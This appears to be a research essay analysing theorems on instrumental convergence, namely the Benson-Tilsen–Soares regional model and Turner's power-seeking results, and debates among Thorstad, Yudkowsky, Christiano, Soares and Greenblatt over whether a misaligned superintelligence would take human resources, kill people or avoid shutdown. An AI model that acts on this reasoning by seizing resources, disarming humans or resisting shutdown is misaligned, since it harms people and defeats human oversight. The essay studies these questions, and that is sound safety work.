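This agent only counts 1s, but the general model allows any scoring of a region's states. Suppose the agent instead gets a utility of V if region h ends exactly as it began, and 0 otherwise. Leaving the region alone is then worth V + 2, and nothing else is worth more than 4, so the agent spares the region whenever V is above 2, whatever the starting pattern. Most people wouldn't want their world frozen like this, but the example shows that "strip or remake" depends on the agent having its own idea of what the region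 should be like, and doesn't follow from the theorems.

### Does the theorem support a catastrophe?

Thorstad objected that Theorems 1 and 2 cover only indifferent agents. The objection to using Theorem 3 concerns how much the agent takes.

A superintelligent agent may well be likely to find it worthwhile, at some point, to move resources out of the human region to benefit other regions. Thorstad finds this neither surprising nor threatening, because most actors sometimes make such transfers, and sometimes they should. An argument for existential risk requires the much stronger claim that the agent is likely to find it worthwhile to take so much that humanity permanently loses power over its future. The theorems don't establish this, because a single purchase is enough to satisfy either Theorem 2 or Theorem 3.

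The agent in the Bit Universe often strips the whole region, but whether it does depends on the weights. Thorstad points out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, and that the paper gives no reason to expect the designers to assign a low weight to the region where they live. If they gave it a large weight, the agent would prefer to move resources into the human region, which isn't obviously bad.

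The best reply is that a large weight isn't enough. In the example where region h started as 0000, raising w above 1 brought resources into the region, and the agent used them to flip every bit. If the inhabitants liked their 0s, a higher weight would only have made the agent more willing to sacrifice other places to get rid of those 0s. So the designers also have to get the agent to rank the region's possible states roughly as its inhabitants would.

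However, the theorems don't establish how hard that is. Thorstad is right that the claims that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's go well beyond what the paper proves. Thorstad also cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments, but recognises that an agent could understand such judgments without being motivated by them. The reply to Thorstad therefore works only if it is hard to give an agent the right motivation, which needs a separate argument.

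Thorstad also thinks that philosophers already have plenty of ways to resist objectionable trade-offs. They have proposed moral constraints on maximising value, extra priority for the worse off, risk aversion, and upper limits on utility. A simpler suggestion is that the agent estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ².

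Multiplying by γ makes a catastrophe less attractive without ruling it out. If an act would be worth 100 times as much as the alternative, a γ of 0.02 still leaves it worth twice as much (assuming the alternative has a γ of 1). Squaring γ would prevent the act in this case, but not if the act were worth 10,000 times as much. Thorstad's other version, in which the agent ignores any act whose γ is below some threshold, avoids this problem but relies on the agent's estimates being good.

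Benson-Tilsen and Soares could accept all of these proposals. They recommend either building agents that don't maximise a utility function, or choosing a utility function that gives the agent the right incentives in the human region. They don't claim that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous. The remaining disagreement is about whether designers could make such changes easily and reliably, and Thorstad argues that anyone who thinks they couldn't needs to give a reason.

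### How much concern would be enough?

So far, the argument about abundant resources has been about an agent that is indifferent to us. Theorem 3 lets us ask whether a very slight concern for us might be enough to keep the agent from taking our resources when there are plenty elsewhere.

Abundance doesn't change how much the agent must care about the human region to leave it alone, even though it makes that region a smaller part of what the agent could have. Suppose a universe has a thousand regions like region a, all starting as 0000, and region h starts as 1111 again. The agent's utility is 2,000 + 4w if it leaves region h alone and 2,002 if it strips it. The extra 2 is now only a tenth of a percent of the total, but the threshold for w is still 1/2. An agent with a w of 0.01 would lose 0.04 and gain 2 by stripping region h, no matter how many other regions it had.

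Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues along these lines in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with energy collectors. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap and give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but it doesn't follow that he will.

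Yudkowsky argues that such an argument depends almost entirely on "if he wanted to" and very little on the size of the fortune. If a superintelligence did want to keep us alive, it wouldn't need a large Solar System to do so. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

This seems right as a reply to people who rely on abundance alone, and Yudkowsky says he is refuting only that argument. It leaves open how likely the agent is to care slightly about us.

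Nate Soares, who co-authored the regional model, discusses the indifferent case in *But why would the AI kill us?* and adds two considerations that the model leaves out. First, harvesting the Sun would freeze Earth even if the agent never took anything from Earth. The agent in the model can spare a region just by staying out of it, but a real agent might also have to hold back elsewhere to spare Earth. Second, humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the first might find it easier to get rid of the humans than to guard against this.

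Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that Soares should put numbers on the argument. Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that would come from not having to slow its industrial expansion to keep Earth habitable, a delay he puts at closer to a month than a year. He argues that because the gain is so small, even a tiny preference about whether humans survive would outweigh it.

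Christiano thinks tiny preferences of this kind are quite plausible. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most human societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on treating fictional characters well. He still considers it about 50% likely that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, but mainly for other reasons, such as wars between AI systems or threats made during the takeover. Carl Shulman agreed with almost all of this and added that guarding against a rival superintelligence would also take few resources, since even several superintelligent police officers for each human would use little compared with keeping the human alive.

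Christiano and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different kinds of concern. Christiano has in mind an agent that would give up a billionth of whatever it has. The agent with a w of 0.01 instead compares what it would lose in region h with what it would gain elsewhere, regardless of its total wealth. Abundance helps us if the agent cares less about additional resources as it gets richer, or if it sets aside a share of its wealth for minor goals, as people often do, but not if it always has an equally good use for the next unit of energy.

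The problem of remaking comes up again in Soares's answer to Christiano. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build an optimised imitation of us, which he doesn't count as survival. He compares this to humans who decide to preserve the environment but might change it deeply because they also want to end the suffering of wild animals. In Bit Universe terms, he doubts that region h starts as 1111.

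In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative, Ryan Greenblatt agrees that keeping humans alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. However, an AI that cared only slightly about us might not save much besides our lives, since it could boil the oceans while keeping people in shelters.

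He also describes cases in which a slight concern wouldn't save even that much. An impatient AI might lose more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. Several AIs might be racing to expand, so that any one of them would fall far behind if it stopped to protect us. Or an AI might never get round to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations.

Greenblatt estimates that there is perhaps an 85% chance that AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, and around a 20% chance that a slight motivation wouldn't be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. Together these give a probability of about 70% that a slight motivation exists and is enough. Once he includes larger motivations and other causes of death, he estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people in expectation, with a 25% chance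 of killing everyone.

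## How much of the result depends on the goal being a sum over regions?

In all three theorems, the agent scores each region and adds up the scores. Many ordinary goals don't work like this. If the theorems held only for such sums, we could learn little from them about agents that rank whole histories.

The regional model makes three assumptions that are easy to run together:

- Utility is a sum, with one term for each region.
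- Regions evolve independently, so an action in one region never directly changes another.
- Only the final state counts.

The first and third are about the agent's goal, and the second is about the world. The proofs depend heavily on the second, but they still hold without the other two if the goal meets some weaker conditions.

### When is a goal a sum?

Economists and decision theorists call the first property additive separability. Suppose you care only about the size, location and rent of a flat. Your utility is additive if you can score each feature separately and add up the scores. For example, a central 40 m² flat with a rent of £500 might score 1 for size, 2 for location and −1 for rent, which makes a total of 2.

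*Separability*, a textbook chapter that uses this example, also describes preferences that no such scores can reproduce. Somebody prefers a 50 m² flat in the centre to a 40 m² flat at the beach if both rent for £500, but prefers the beach flat if both rent for £400. In a sum, the rent would add the same amount to both flats' totals, so changing it could never reverse their order.

Preferences are strongly separable if the ranking of two options never depends on the features the options share. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved that strong separability is essentially equivalent to additivity when at least three features matter and the features vary continuously. In a model with finitely many states, such as the regional one, strong separability is still necessary for a sum but not always sufficient.

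We have reason to expect separability when each feature corresponds to one of your basic desires. If you want happiness for its own sake, more of it should be an improvement whenever everything else you care about stays the same. *Separability* suggests that if your preferences aren't separable, the list of features has probably left out one of your desires. For example, if you want wine occasionally but not every day, a list of the days on which you drink it leaves out your desire for variety.

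This reasoning doesn't carry over to regions, because a desire can concern several regions at once. Someone who wants a species of frog to survive somewhere will care much more about the frogs in Peru if the ones in Brazil have died out.

Sums over time have a similar problem. In *The value of living longer*, the philosopher John Broome compares two populations in which exactly two people are alive at any time and everyone is equally well off. People in one population live twice as long as people in the other. The two populations are identical at every moment, so any method that values each moment separately has to rate them as equally good, though most people would say the longer lives are better.

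Broome's argument rules out more than sums. It applies to any valuation of the form

G = v(v₁(time 1), v₂(time 2), …, v_T(time T))

where v can combine the values of the separate times in any way that increases with each of them.

Counting a person's lifespan as part of their wellbeing at every moment doesn't fix the method. Broome compares a population in which everybody lives for two years with one in which some people live for three years and the rest for one. In both, two people are alive at every moment and their lifespans add up to four years, so the method again rates the populations equally. But the second population divides the same amount of living among more people, so the average lifespan is only a year and a half. The method goes wrong because longer-lived people are present at more moments, so it counts them more often.

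In *Population, separability, and discounting*, Broome gives equality between whole lives as another example of a value that doesn't show up at any single moment. Suppose everybody in a society is badly off when young and well off when old. At each moment, that society can look the same as one where half the people are badly off all their lives.

### Theorems 1 and 2 need only indifference

Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that Theorem 1 uses no facts about the utility function except the agent's indifference to region i. Their paper doesn't develop this further or include the three generalisations below, but each generalisation takes only a small change to their proofs.

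For the first generalisation, let the agent's utility be any function W of the final states of the regions other than i, not necessarily a sum. The two strategies compared in Lemma 1 lead to the same states outside region i, so W is the same for both. Theorem 1 then follows as before.

For Theorem 2, let u be the highest value of W that the agent can achieve if it gets nothing from region i. The original proof split the agent's utility into a part for region i and a part for everywhere else. This doesn't require a sum over all the regions, because if region i makes no difference, the part for everywhere else is the whole utility. If the agent carries out plan b together with the lunch, its utility is W(b). If it uses only null actions in region i, its utility is at most u. So if W(b) > u, every optimal strategy has a non-null action in region i. ∎

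For example, suppose an agent in the Bit Universe wants 1s in both region a and region b, and its utility is the number of 1s in whichever region has fewer. Both regions start as 0000, and the agent has no energy. Without region h, it can make four 1s, two in each region, for a utility of 2. With all four bits of region h, it can make six, for a utility of 3. Burning only two bits of region h would give it a fifth 1, but its utility would still be 2. Every optimal strategy therefore burns all of region h, even though the agent's utility isn't a sum over regions.

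### Theorem 3 without a sum

In Theorem 3 the agent cares about region i, and Δ measures how much. If utility isn't a sum over regions, how much the agent cares about region i can depend on what has happened elsewhere, so we need a more general measure.

Let r be an arrangement of all the regions other than i, and define

V(r) = the lowest utility over all states of region i, given r

D = the largest difference that the state of region i can make, given any r

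Let v₀ be the highest V that the agent can achieve if it gets nothing from region i. Suppose a compatible cheap lunch in region i supplies the resources for a plan b elsewhere. If

V(b) > v₀ + D

then every optimal strategy has a non-null action in region i.

To prove this, note that the lunch and b together have a utility of at least V(b), however much damage the lunch does. A strategy with only null actions in region i leaves the other regions in some arrangement r with V(r) ≤ v₀, and the state of region i can add at most D to that. Its utility is therefore at most v₀ + D, which is less than V(b). ∎

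If utility is a sum, D equals Δ and we get the original Theorem 3. The proof uses D only for strategies that take nothing from region i, so it's enough for D to bound the importance of region i in arrangements the agent can reach without taking anything from it.

### From final states to whole histories

The third assumption is also stronger than it needs to be. Suppose the agent's utility is any function of what happens outside region i, including every state and every action there from the first step to the last. The function has to ignore two things:

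- what happens in region i
- what is in the agent's resource pool, and where it came from

Lemma 1 still holds, because its two strategies match outside region i at every step, not only at the end. The proof of Theorem 2 also works unchanged if u is the highest utility the agent can get outside region i over the whole history. The agent's utility must not depend on the pool, because a cheap lunch leaves the pool larger, and an agent that disliked holding resources might prefer to skip the lunch.

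This version covers both the original model and Thorstad's restatement, which adds up utility over time. Suppose that, in the example with region a at 0000, the indifferent agent counts the 1s in that region after each of ten steps. Energy from one step is available at the next.

| | 1s in region a after each step | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without region h | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 17 |
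| With region h | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 30 |

Each agent burns region h. The one that adds up utility over time has to start immediately, while the one that cares only about the final state can wait until step 6.

The restatement changes two details. Thorstad measures an agent's concern for a region by the most the region can matter at one moment. If utility adds up over ten steps, the region can matter ten times as much, so D has to be ten times larger. Thorstad also keeps the agent's plan for the other regions fixed when adding the lunch. The lunch then can't increase an indifferent agent's utility, because the extra resources go unused. The original Theorem 2 lets the agent switch to a plan that uses them.

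Sums over time are common in this literature because they are standard in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns from numerical rewards. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* lists this as a limitation of earlier theorems and instead uses decision trees with an arbitrary utility function over final outcomes.

The writer from earlier wants somebody to read their book in each of the next thousand years. Suppose keeping the book in print takes one unit of paper a year, the writer has 600 units, and region i contains another 400, free to take. The writer's utility is 1 if the book has a reader every year, and 0 otherwise, so the writer can only reach 1 by using the paper in region i. If the writer doesn't care about region i or where the paper comes from, every optimal strategy takes paper from region i. The original theorems didn't cover this goal.

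If the twitching robot's utility depends only on its own twitches and it has enough power for all of them, it already has the highest possible utility. Theorem 1 applies to it, but Theorem 2 doesn't. If its battery would run out before the last twitch, Theorem 2 would apply too.

None of this covers the function that assigns 1 to a single complete history of the universe and 0 to every other. That function depends on every region, since one misplaced grain of sand anywhere reduces its value to 0.

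### Goals that break the result

Some goals give the agent a reason to leave region h alone, however useful its resources would be. In the table below, region a starts as 0000 and region h as 1111. The agent has no energy, and N is the number of 1s in region a at the end, which you can think of as paperclips.

| Utility | Best result if the agent leaves region h alone | Best result if it burns all of region h |
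| --- | --- | --- |
| N | 2 | 4 |
| N if region h ends as it began, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 |
| N if region h ends as it began, otherwise 0.75N | 2 | 3 |
| N, minus 3 if the agent ever took energy from region h | 2 | 1 |

The agent in the second row wants paperclips outside region h but counts them only if region h is untouched. The more paperclips it has, the more it stands to lose by disturbing region h. In the generalised Theorem 3, V is always 0 for this agent, because in the worst case region h has changed and none of the paperclips count. Extra resources can't raise V, so the theorem's condition never holds.

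A sum over regions can include a fixed bonus for leaving region h as it was, but this gives weaker protection. A bonus of 10 is enough here, but if each region had a hundred bits, burning region h would raise N from 50 to 100, and the agent would give up the bonus. The agent in the second row would still leave region h alone, because it would otherwise lose all 50 of its paperclips.

However, this agent still wants resources from everywhere else. If we add a region c that makes no difference to its utility, it will burn region c to get a utility of 4. The agent would also have a strong reason to stop the people in region h from building a house. And it would be willing to take something from region h if it could later put everything back exactly as it was, because the goal concerns only how region h ends up.

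The agent in the third row loses only a quarter of the value of its paperclips if it disturbs region h. In this universe, it accepts the loss because burning region h doubles the number of paperclips. In general, if disturbing region h multiplies their value by q, the agent burns region h when

q × (paperclips with region h) > (paperclips without region h)

This changes the argument about abundance. In the earlier thousand-region example, burning region h raised the number of 1s only from 2,000 to 2,002, but the small gain didn't protect the region from an agent that adds up utilities. For an agent whose concern multiplies the value of everything else, a loss of slightly more than 0.1% is enough to protect region h, compared with more than 50% in the two-region universe.

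The AI that Paul Christiano imagined has a concern of this kind, so whether abundance helps us depends partly on how the agent combines its concern for us with its other goals.

Without uncertainty, this agent behaves just like one that maximises the logarithm of its utility (as long as the utility is positive), because taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the agent's concern for region h becomes a fixed bonus again. But the agent now values paperclips by the logarithm of their number, so each extra one is worth less than the last.

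The fourth agent doesn't care what state region h ends in, so it is indifferent to region h by the original definition, but it does care about having taken energy from there. The original model can't represent this goal, because utility in that model depends only on a history's final state. The extension to whole histories also excludes this goal, because the agent's utility depends on what it has done in region h.

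The generalised Theorem 3 does apply if we let V and D range over histories of region h and not just its final states. D is 3, so the agent would take resources from region h if it could gain more than 3 elsewhere. The fixed penalty also does nothing to protect region h from other people, or from destructive actions that yield no resources. Rules about the agent's own conduct can be fixed penalties of this kind, but some are absolute, so no gain elsewhere would lead the agent to break them.

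One way Thorstad lists to resist objectionable trade-offs is a goal that depends on where resources came from. Under this goal, if the agent uses stolen resources to create new people, their lives add nothing to its utility unless they would have existed anyway.

How far the goal discourages theft depends largely on what counts as using stolen resources. An agent could heat its factories with stolen coal and use the legitimately acquired coal it saved to support a new population. That population wouldn't use any stolen coal directly, but it wouldn't exist without the theft. Even if the goal rules this out, the agent might steal for another purpose, such as improving the lives of existing people.

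### What if the regions affect each other?

All these generalisations still assume that regions evolve independently. Without that assumption, Lemma 1 fails, because taking something from region i can change what happens elsewhere.

Retaliation is one way this can happen. If the people in region h respond to theft by blowing up their own mines, the model can include this in how region h changes, and the lunch becomes less attractive or disappears. The model can't include an attack on region a, because nothing that happens in region h can directly change region a.

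Suppose that, if the agent takes anything from region h, its inhabitants try to destroy region a and succeed with probability p. An indifferent agent then expects a utility of 4(1 − p) if it burns region h and 2 if it doesn't. It takes the resources if p is less than 1/2 and leaves them alone if p is greater.

We can adjust Theorem 2 by subtracting the most harm that taking from region i could do elsewhere. If the agent still does better than it could with only null actions in region i, every optimal strategy takes something. But this is much harder to check than the original condition, because you have to know how region i affects everywhere else, not just which useful resources it contains.

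Interaction between regions can also make the agent more likely to interfere. In the original model, null actions have no instrumental value because they produce no resources for use elsewhere. But if the people in region h can attack region a, the agent may want to disarm them even when they have nothing worth taking. Nate Soares's worry that humans might build a rival superintelligence is an example.

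Other agents may also respond to what the agent is like, not just to what it does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as an exception to the usual convergent goals. An agent would normally want to keep its goals unchanged, but it might do better to adopt a goal of always honouring contracts if this made others more willing to deal with it.

Suppose the people in region h would destroy all their resources before a thief could get them, but would give two units of energy to an agent they could trust. In the two-region example, the untrustworthy agent gets a utility of 2 and the trustworthy one gets 3. An agent that cares only about region a would therefore gain by changing its goal. This works only if the people in region h can tell what the agent's real goal is and can destroy the resources in time.

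### Resources as the links between distant places

Real places always affect each other to some extent, so we need to know whether the argument works for regions that are only roughly independent. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has sketched an account of resources that starts from regions like these.

Most details of one part of the world don't predictably affect distant parts. The gravity of a faraway star, for example, depends on its mass and position, and hardly at all on the currents of plasma inside it. *The Telephone Theorem* gives a reason for this. Physics is local, so information has to pass through many layers to travel far, and the only information that survives is what deterministic constraints transmit perfectly. In a sealed box of gas, for instance, the total energy stays the same, while the initial positions of the molecules soon become useless for prediction.

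An agent that cares only about distant things has reason to control only the few nearby variables that affect them. Agents with very different distant goals will often want to control the same variables, and Wentworth proposes that these variables are what we call resources.

In a long strategy game, for example, a player can move units anywhere and rebuild any building, so the current positions of units and buildings don't matter much. What the player can do later depends mostly on how much money and material they have. The same reasoning applies to the distant future as to a distant region.

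The regional model is an extreme case in which only the agent's pool connects the regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include the pool as an assumption, whereas Wentworth hopes to derive something like it from the structure of the world.

This also helps explain why it matters so little whether the goal is a sum. If an agent cares only about what happens outside region i, then region i matters to it only through what comes out of it, whether or not its goal is a sum. The goals that break the result depend on more information than the pool contains. An agent that values paperclips only if region h is untouched needs to know the exact state of region h. An agent that objects to theft needs to know where each unit of energy came from, so two identical units may not be interchangeable for it.

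Wentworth's account is still a sketch, and it doesn't show that agents who want to control the same variable will all want more of it. One agent may want more sunlight to reach a planet while another wants less. The regional model avoids this problem by assuming that surplus resources are always harmless. In the real world, we can predict that agents will try to accumulate a particular resource only if a surplus of it is harmless to them.

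## Do most goals over histories favour keeping control if nothing is assumed about their form?

To predict anything with the regional model, we have to know something about the agent's goal, such as which region makes no difference to it. Alex Turner's method doesn't require this. It starts from any utility function, forms a family of related functions, and counts how many of them favour each option.

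Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the method for reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost is about to catch the player. Going left means immediate death, while other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, simplify this to three outcomes. The player goes left and meets the ghost, or goes right and ends up with a cherry or an apple.

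Suppose the agent's utility function assigns 10 to the ghost, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. Its permuted variants are all the functions that assign the same three numbers to the three outcomes, in any order.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

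Going right is best in four of the six variants. Any three different numbers would give the same split, and the split doesn't depend on Pac-Man's actual scoring rules.

Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote among the variants. Every utility function belongs to exactly one family, and "most goals favour going right" means that in every family, at least as many variants favour going right as favour the alternative. Each variant counts equally, even if nobody would ever build an agent with that goal.

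### Why the larger set of options wins

Turner and colleagues proved only that at least half of the goals favour the larger set, and they asked whether the share would be greater for a much larger set. Turner and Tadepalli proved that it is.

If a set of options B contains n separate copies of another set A, then for every utility function, the best option in B has at least as much utility as the best option in A under at least n/(n + 1) of its permuted variants.

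If each option leads to one outcome for certain, a copy of A is a set of the same number of other outcomes. In the Pac-Man example, B contains two copies of A (the cherry and the apple), so the rule gives 2/3.

The rule holds in this case because any variant in which A wins outright can be turned into one in which B wins, and there are n ways to do this. When A wins outright, its highest score is above every score in B. Swapping the scores in A with those in any one of the n copies in B moves that highest score into B, so B wins.

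We also have to check that we never count the same variant twice. In each new variant, the highest score in A and B together is in the copy we used for the exchange. We can therefore tell which exchange we made and reverse it to recover the variant we started from. So for every variant in which A wins, there are at least n others in which B wins. Any remaining variants are ties. ∎

The rule's lower bound is slightly loose if the larger set isn't an exact multiple of the smaller one. Suppose dying leaves 2 possible outcomes and surviving leaves 51. The 51 contain 25 separate copies of the 2, so by the rule at least 25/26 of the variants, or 96.15%, favour surviving. If all the scores differ, the true share is 51/53, or 96.23%, because each of the 53 outcomes has the highest score in equally many variants.

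Gambles are harder to compare, since exchanging scores can't turn a sure thing into a gamble. Suppose one move leads to x for certain, while another leads to y or z on the toss of a fair coin. If the three scores are 10, 9 and 0, the sure thing is better in four of the six variants. If they are 10, 1 and 0, it is better in only two. Neither option is better in most variants of every family, so we can't conclude that most goals favour either one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches the related conclusion, in a more abstract framework, that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer.

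An agent doesn't have to want good outcomes to go right in most of the variants. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that always picks the outcome with the *lowest* utility. It also goes right in four of the six variants, since the lowest score usually falls on a piece of fruit too. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random goes right two-thirds of the time, but one that picks its next *move* at random goes right only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

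Chess programmers have come across the same effect. A chess program normally looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach. Even when the scores are random, a program that looks further ahead consistently beats one that doesn't. A move that leads to more positions is more likely to lead to one with an extreme score, so the program tends to choose moves that give its pieces more freedom, which is also a good way to play chess.

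### Four pixels and three steps

Turner has extended the method from states to histories, using a world made of pixels. In a small version, the agent watches a picture with four pixels, all white at first. At each of three steps, it flips one pixel from white to black or from black to white. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, the picture freezes after that flip, and the agent's later actions have no effect. Flipping pixel 1 later does not freeze the picture.

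Let the agent's utility be any function of the three pictures it sees, and compare two first moves:

- After flipping pixel 1, the agent can see only one sequence of pictures.
- After flipping pixel 2, it has two more moves with four choices each, so it can bring about 4 × 4 = 16 sequences.

Whatever utility function we start from, the scaling rule implies that at least 16/17 of its variants (about 94%) rate flipping pixel 2 at least as highly as flipping pixel 1. Turner's original version has 10,000 pixels and 50 steps. Flipping pixel 2 then leaves 10¹⁹⁶ possible sequences, so at most about one variant in 10¹⁹⁶ strictly prefers flipping pixel 1, the fatal move.

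The argument also covers a partial loss of control. Suppose that flipping pixel 1, instead of freezing the picture, left the agent able to flip only pixels 1 and 2 from then on. The agent could still bring about 2 × 2 = 4 sequences. The 16 sequences available after flipping pixel 2 contain four separate copies of this set, so at least 4/5 of variants would weakly prefer to flip pixel 2.

"Control" here means being able to bring about many different histories. The count doesn't establish that most goals favour having money or social influence, because that would require showing that money or influence lets the agent bring about more histories. Keeping options open can also mean leaving things alone. Turner and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Their results suggest that most goals favour not breaking the vase straight away, because the robot can't restore it.

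### Counting the agent's actions too

If the utility function depends on the agent's moves as well as the pictures, the moves count as part of the history. After flipping pixel 1, the agent's moves no longer affect the picture, but it can still choose between four moves at each remaining step. That gives 16 action-observation histories, the same number as after flipping pixel 2.

There is no longer a majority. Exchanging the scores of the 16 histories on one side with those of the 16 on the other turns every variant that prefers pixel 1 into one that prefers pixel 2, and vice versa, so equal numbers of variants strictly prefer each pixel.

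The difference shows in the functions that assign 1 to a single history and 0 to all others. There are 64 possible action-observation histories, so the agent can fully satisfy 64 such functions. Of these, 16 require it to start with pixel 1 and 16 require it to start with pixel 2. If the functions depend only on the pictures, the agent can fully satisfy 49 of them, and only one of those requires it to start with pixel 1.

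An agent with a randomly chosen utility function over action-observation histories would appear to act at random. Each of the 64 sequences of moves is equally likely to be its favourite, so we couldn't predict that it would avoid the fatal move.

Turner and Tadepalli draw a similar contrast using the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player starts with five moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that every move except climbing down the ladder leads to death. If an agent's goal scores only its first move, and gives each move a different score, a fatal move scores highest in four-fifths of the goal's variants. If the goal scores what happens much later, most variants favour the ladder, because a living player can reach more outcomes than a dead one.

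They find the first kind of agent less worrying but also less useful, since people generally want an AI system to achieve a result, not just make a particular move.

### Goals about states lie in between

The sums of rewards used in reinforcement learning are a much narrower class of goals than all functions of the pictures, because the reward for a state can't depend on how the agent got there.

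Suppose the state records the picture, the time step and whether the agent is still in control. Suppose also that the world stays in its final state for ever, and that the agent maximises its average reward per step. Rewards received before the final state then don't affect the average, so only the final state matters.

The agent can reach far fewer final states than histories. Each flip changes whether the number of black pixels is even or odd, so only 8 of the 16 pictures can appear at any given step. An agent that started with pixel 2 can reach 7 of these after three steps and all 8 after four or more. (If it could also skip a turn, it would eventually be able to reach all 16.) An agent that started with pixel 1 still has only one possible final state.

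If all the scores are different, the share of variants that prefer pixel 2 to pixel 1 depends on the number of steps:

| Steps | Goal about the pictures seen | Goal about the final state | Goal about actions and pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 16/17 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 64/65 | 8/9 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 256/257 | 8/9 | 1/2 |
| 50 | All but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ | 8/9 | 1/2 |

Each extra step multiplies the number of possible picture sequences by four, but the number of possible final pictures soon stops growing. So the majority for control approaches 100% for goals about picture sequences but stays at 8/9 for goals about final states. The majority for goals about final states could still be very large in a world with more pixels, which would have many more possible final pictures.

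Turner concludes that giving a perfect planner a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving it a random reward function over states. This follows from the table, but if the goal can also depend on actions, it is no longer true that most goals favour keeping control.

The majority also depends on how patient the agent is. If it cares only about the next state, flipping pixel 1 and flipping pixel 2 each lead to one possible picture, so the variants of its goal split evenly between the two actions.

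Turner and colleagues show that if a patient agent could remain in a state for ever, and can reach at least two other such states, most variants of any reward function favour ending up somewhere other than the first state. A robot that can idle anywhere in a room will therefore tend not to stay at any particular spot, though it may well pass through it. If the designers represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, it can't pass through that state on the way to another, so most variants favour avoiding shutdown completely.

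The option that gives an agent more power isn't always the one that most goals favour. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by the average reward an agent could achieve from there, across many reward functions. In an example from their appendix, going north leads to a position with a power of 3/4 (the average value of the highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1), while going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3 (the average for the highest of two). But going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

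### Whole histories and reversible worlds

World-histories include the agent's actions, so in a deterministic world each sequence of actions leads to its own history. If the agent always has the same number of actions to choose from, every first move leaves it with the same number of possible histories. So when goals can depend on anything in the history, no majority of them favours keeping control, at least in this setting.

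Many individual goals over world-histories still favour control, such as a goal that concerns only the pictures. An agent with that goal wants the same things as before. The count changes because we now group the goal with those we get by reassigning scores between whole histories, and most of those depend on more than the pictures.

This also answers the objection that the result seems absurd because it implies that a passive log can make resources less useful. If we add a log that records every action and affects nothing else, and goals can depend on it, then most goals no longer favour keeping control. Resources remain just as useful for every goal that ignores the log, but the log adds a huge number of goals that don't ignore it.

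Goals about final states can split evenly for the same reason. If the agent can see the entire world, and each state always reveals the previous state and the action taken, then different sequences of actions must end in different states. The final state therefore records the whole history, as the logbook beside the lamp does.

The picture in the pixel world doesn't keep such a record, even though an agent in control can undo any flip. Flipping pixel 2 and then pixel 3 produces the same picture as flipping them in the opposite order. For the final state to record every action, there must be only one way to reach each state, and being able to undo actions doesn't guarantee that.

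If the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of the universe might meet this condition. For example, the agent's buttons might warm the air slightly each time it pressed them, even after they had stopped working. But a camera pointed at the four pixels wouldn't record this warming. For goals that depend only on what the camera shows, at least 16/17 of variants still weakly prefer to flip pixel 2. Reversible physics therefore removes the majority only if the agent's goal can depend on such tiny details.

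The result can seem arbitrary because it depends on how we describe the states. We could describe Pac-Man's "game over" as a single state, but if we describe it as an astronomical number of states that look alike, most goals would favour dying immediately. Turner replies that the way the designers encode the agent's observations and actions determines which description applies. If the program receives the same screen after every fatal move to the left, its reward function can't distinguish between different versions of that screen. That seems right once an agent exists, but the designers still have to choose the encoding, and different choices can give different majorities.

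### What if a disabled agent has fewer actions?

The even split relies on a disabled agent having as many actions to choose from as a working one. In the pixel world, a disabled agent keeps pressing buttons that no longer do anything, whereas a computer without electricity doesn't press any buttons. The counts below use Turner's method but aren't in his papers.

Suppose that after the agent flips pixel 1, its only possible action at each later step is to do nothing. Then only one action-observation history can follow flipping pixel 1, while 16 can still follow flipping pixel 2. For at least 16/17 of variants, flipping pixel 2 is again at least as good as flipping pixel 1, even though the goal can depend on every action.

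Resources can make the count unequal in the same way, because many actions in the regional model require them. For example, suppose a Bit Universe has two steps and two regions, *a* and *h*, each with four bits, each either 0 or 1, and the agent has no energy. The two first-step actions to compare are halting in both regions and burning one particular bit of region *h* while halting in region *a*.

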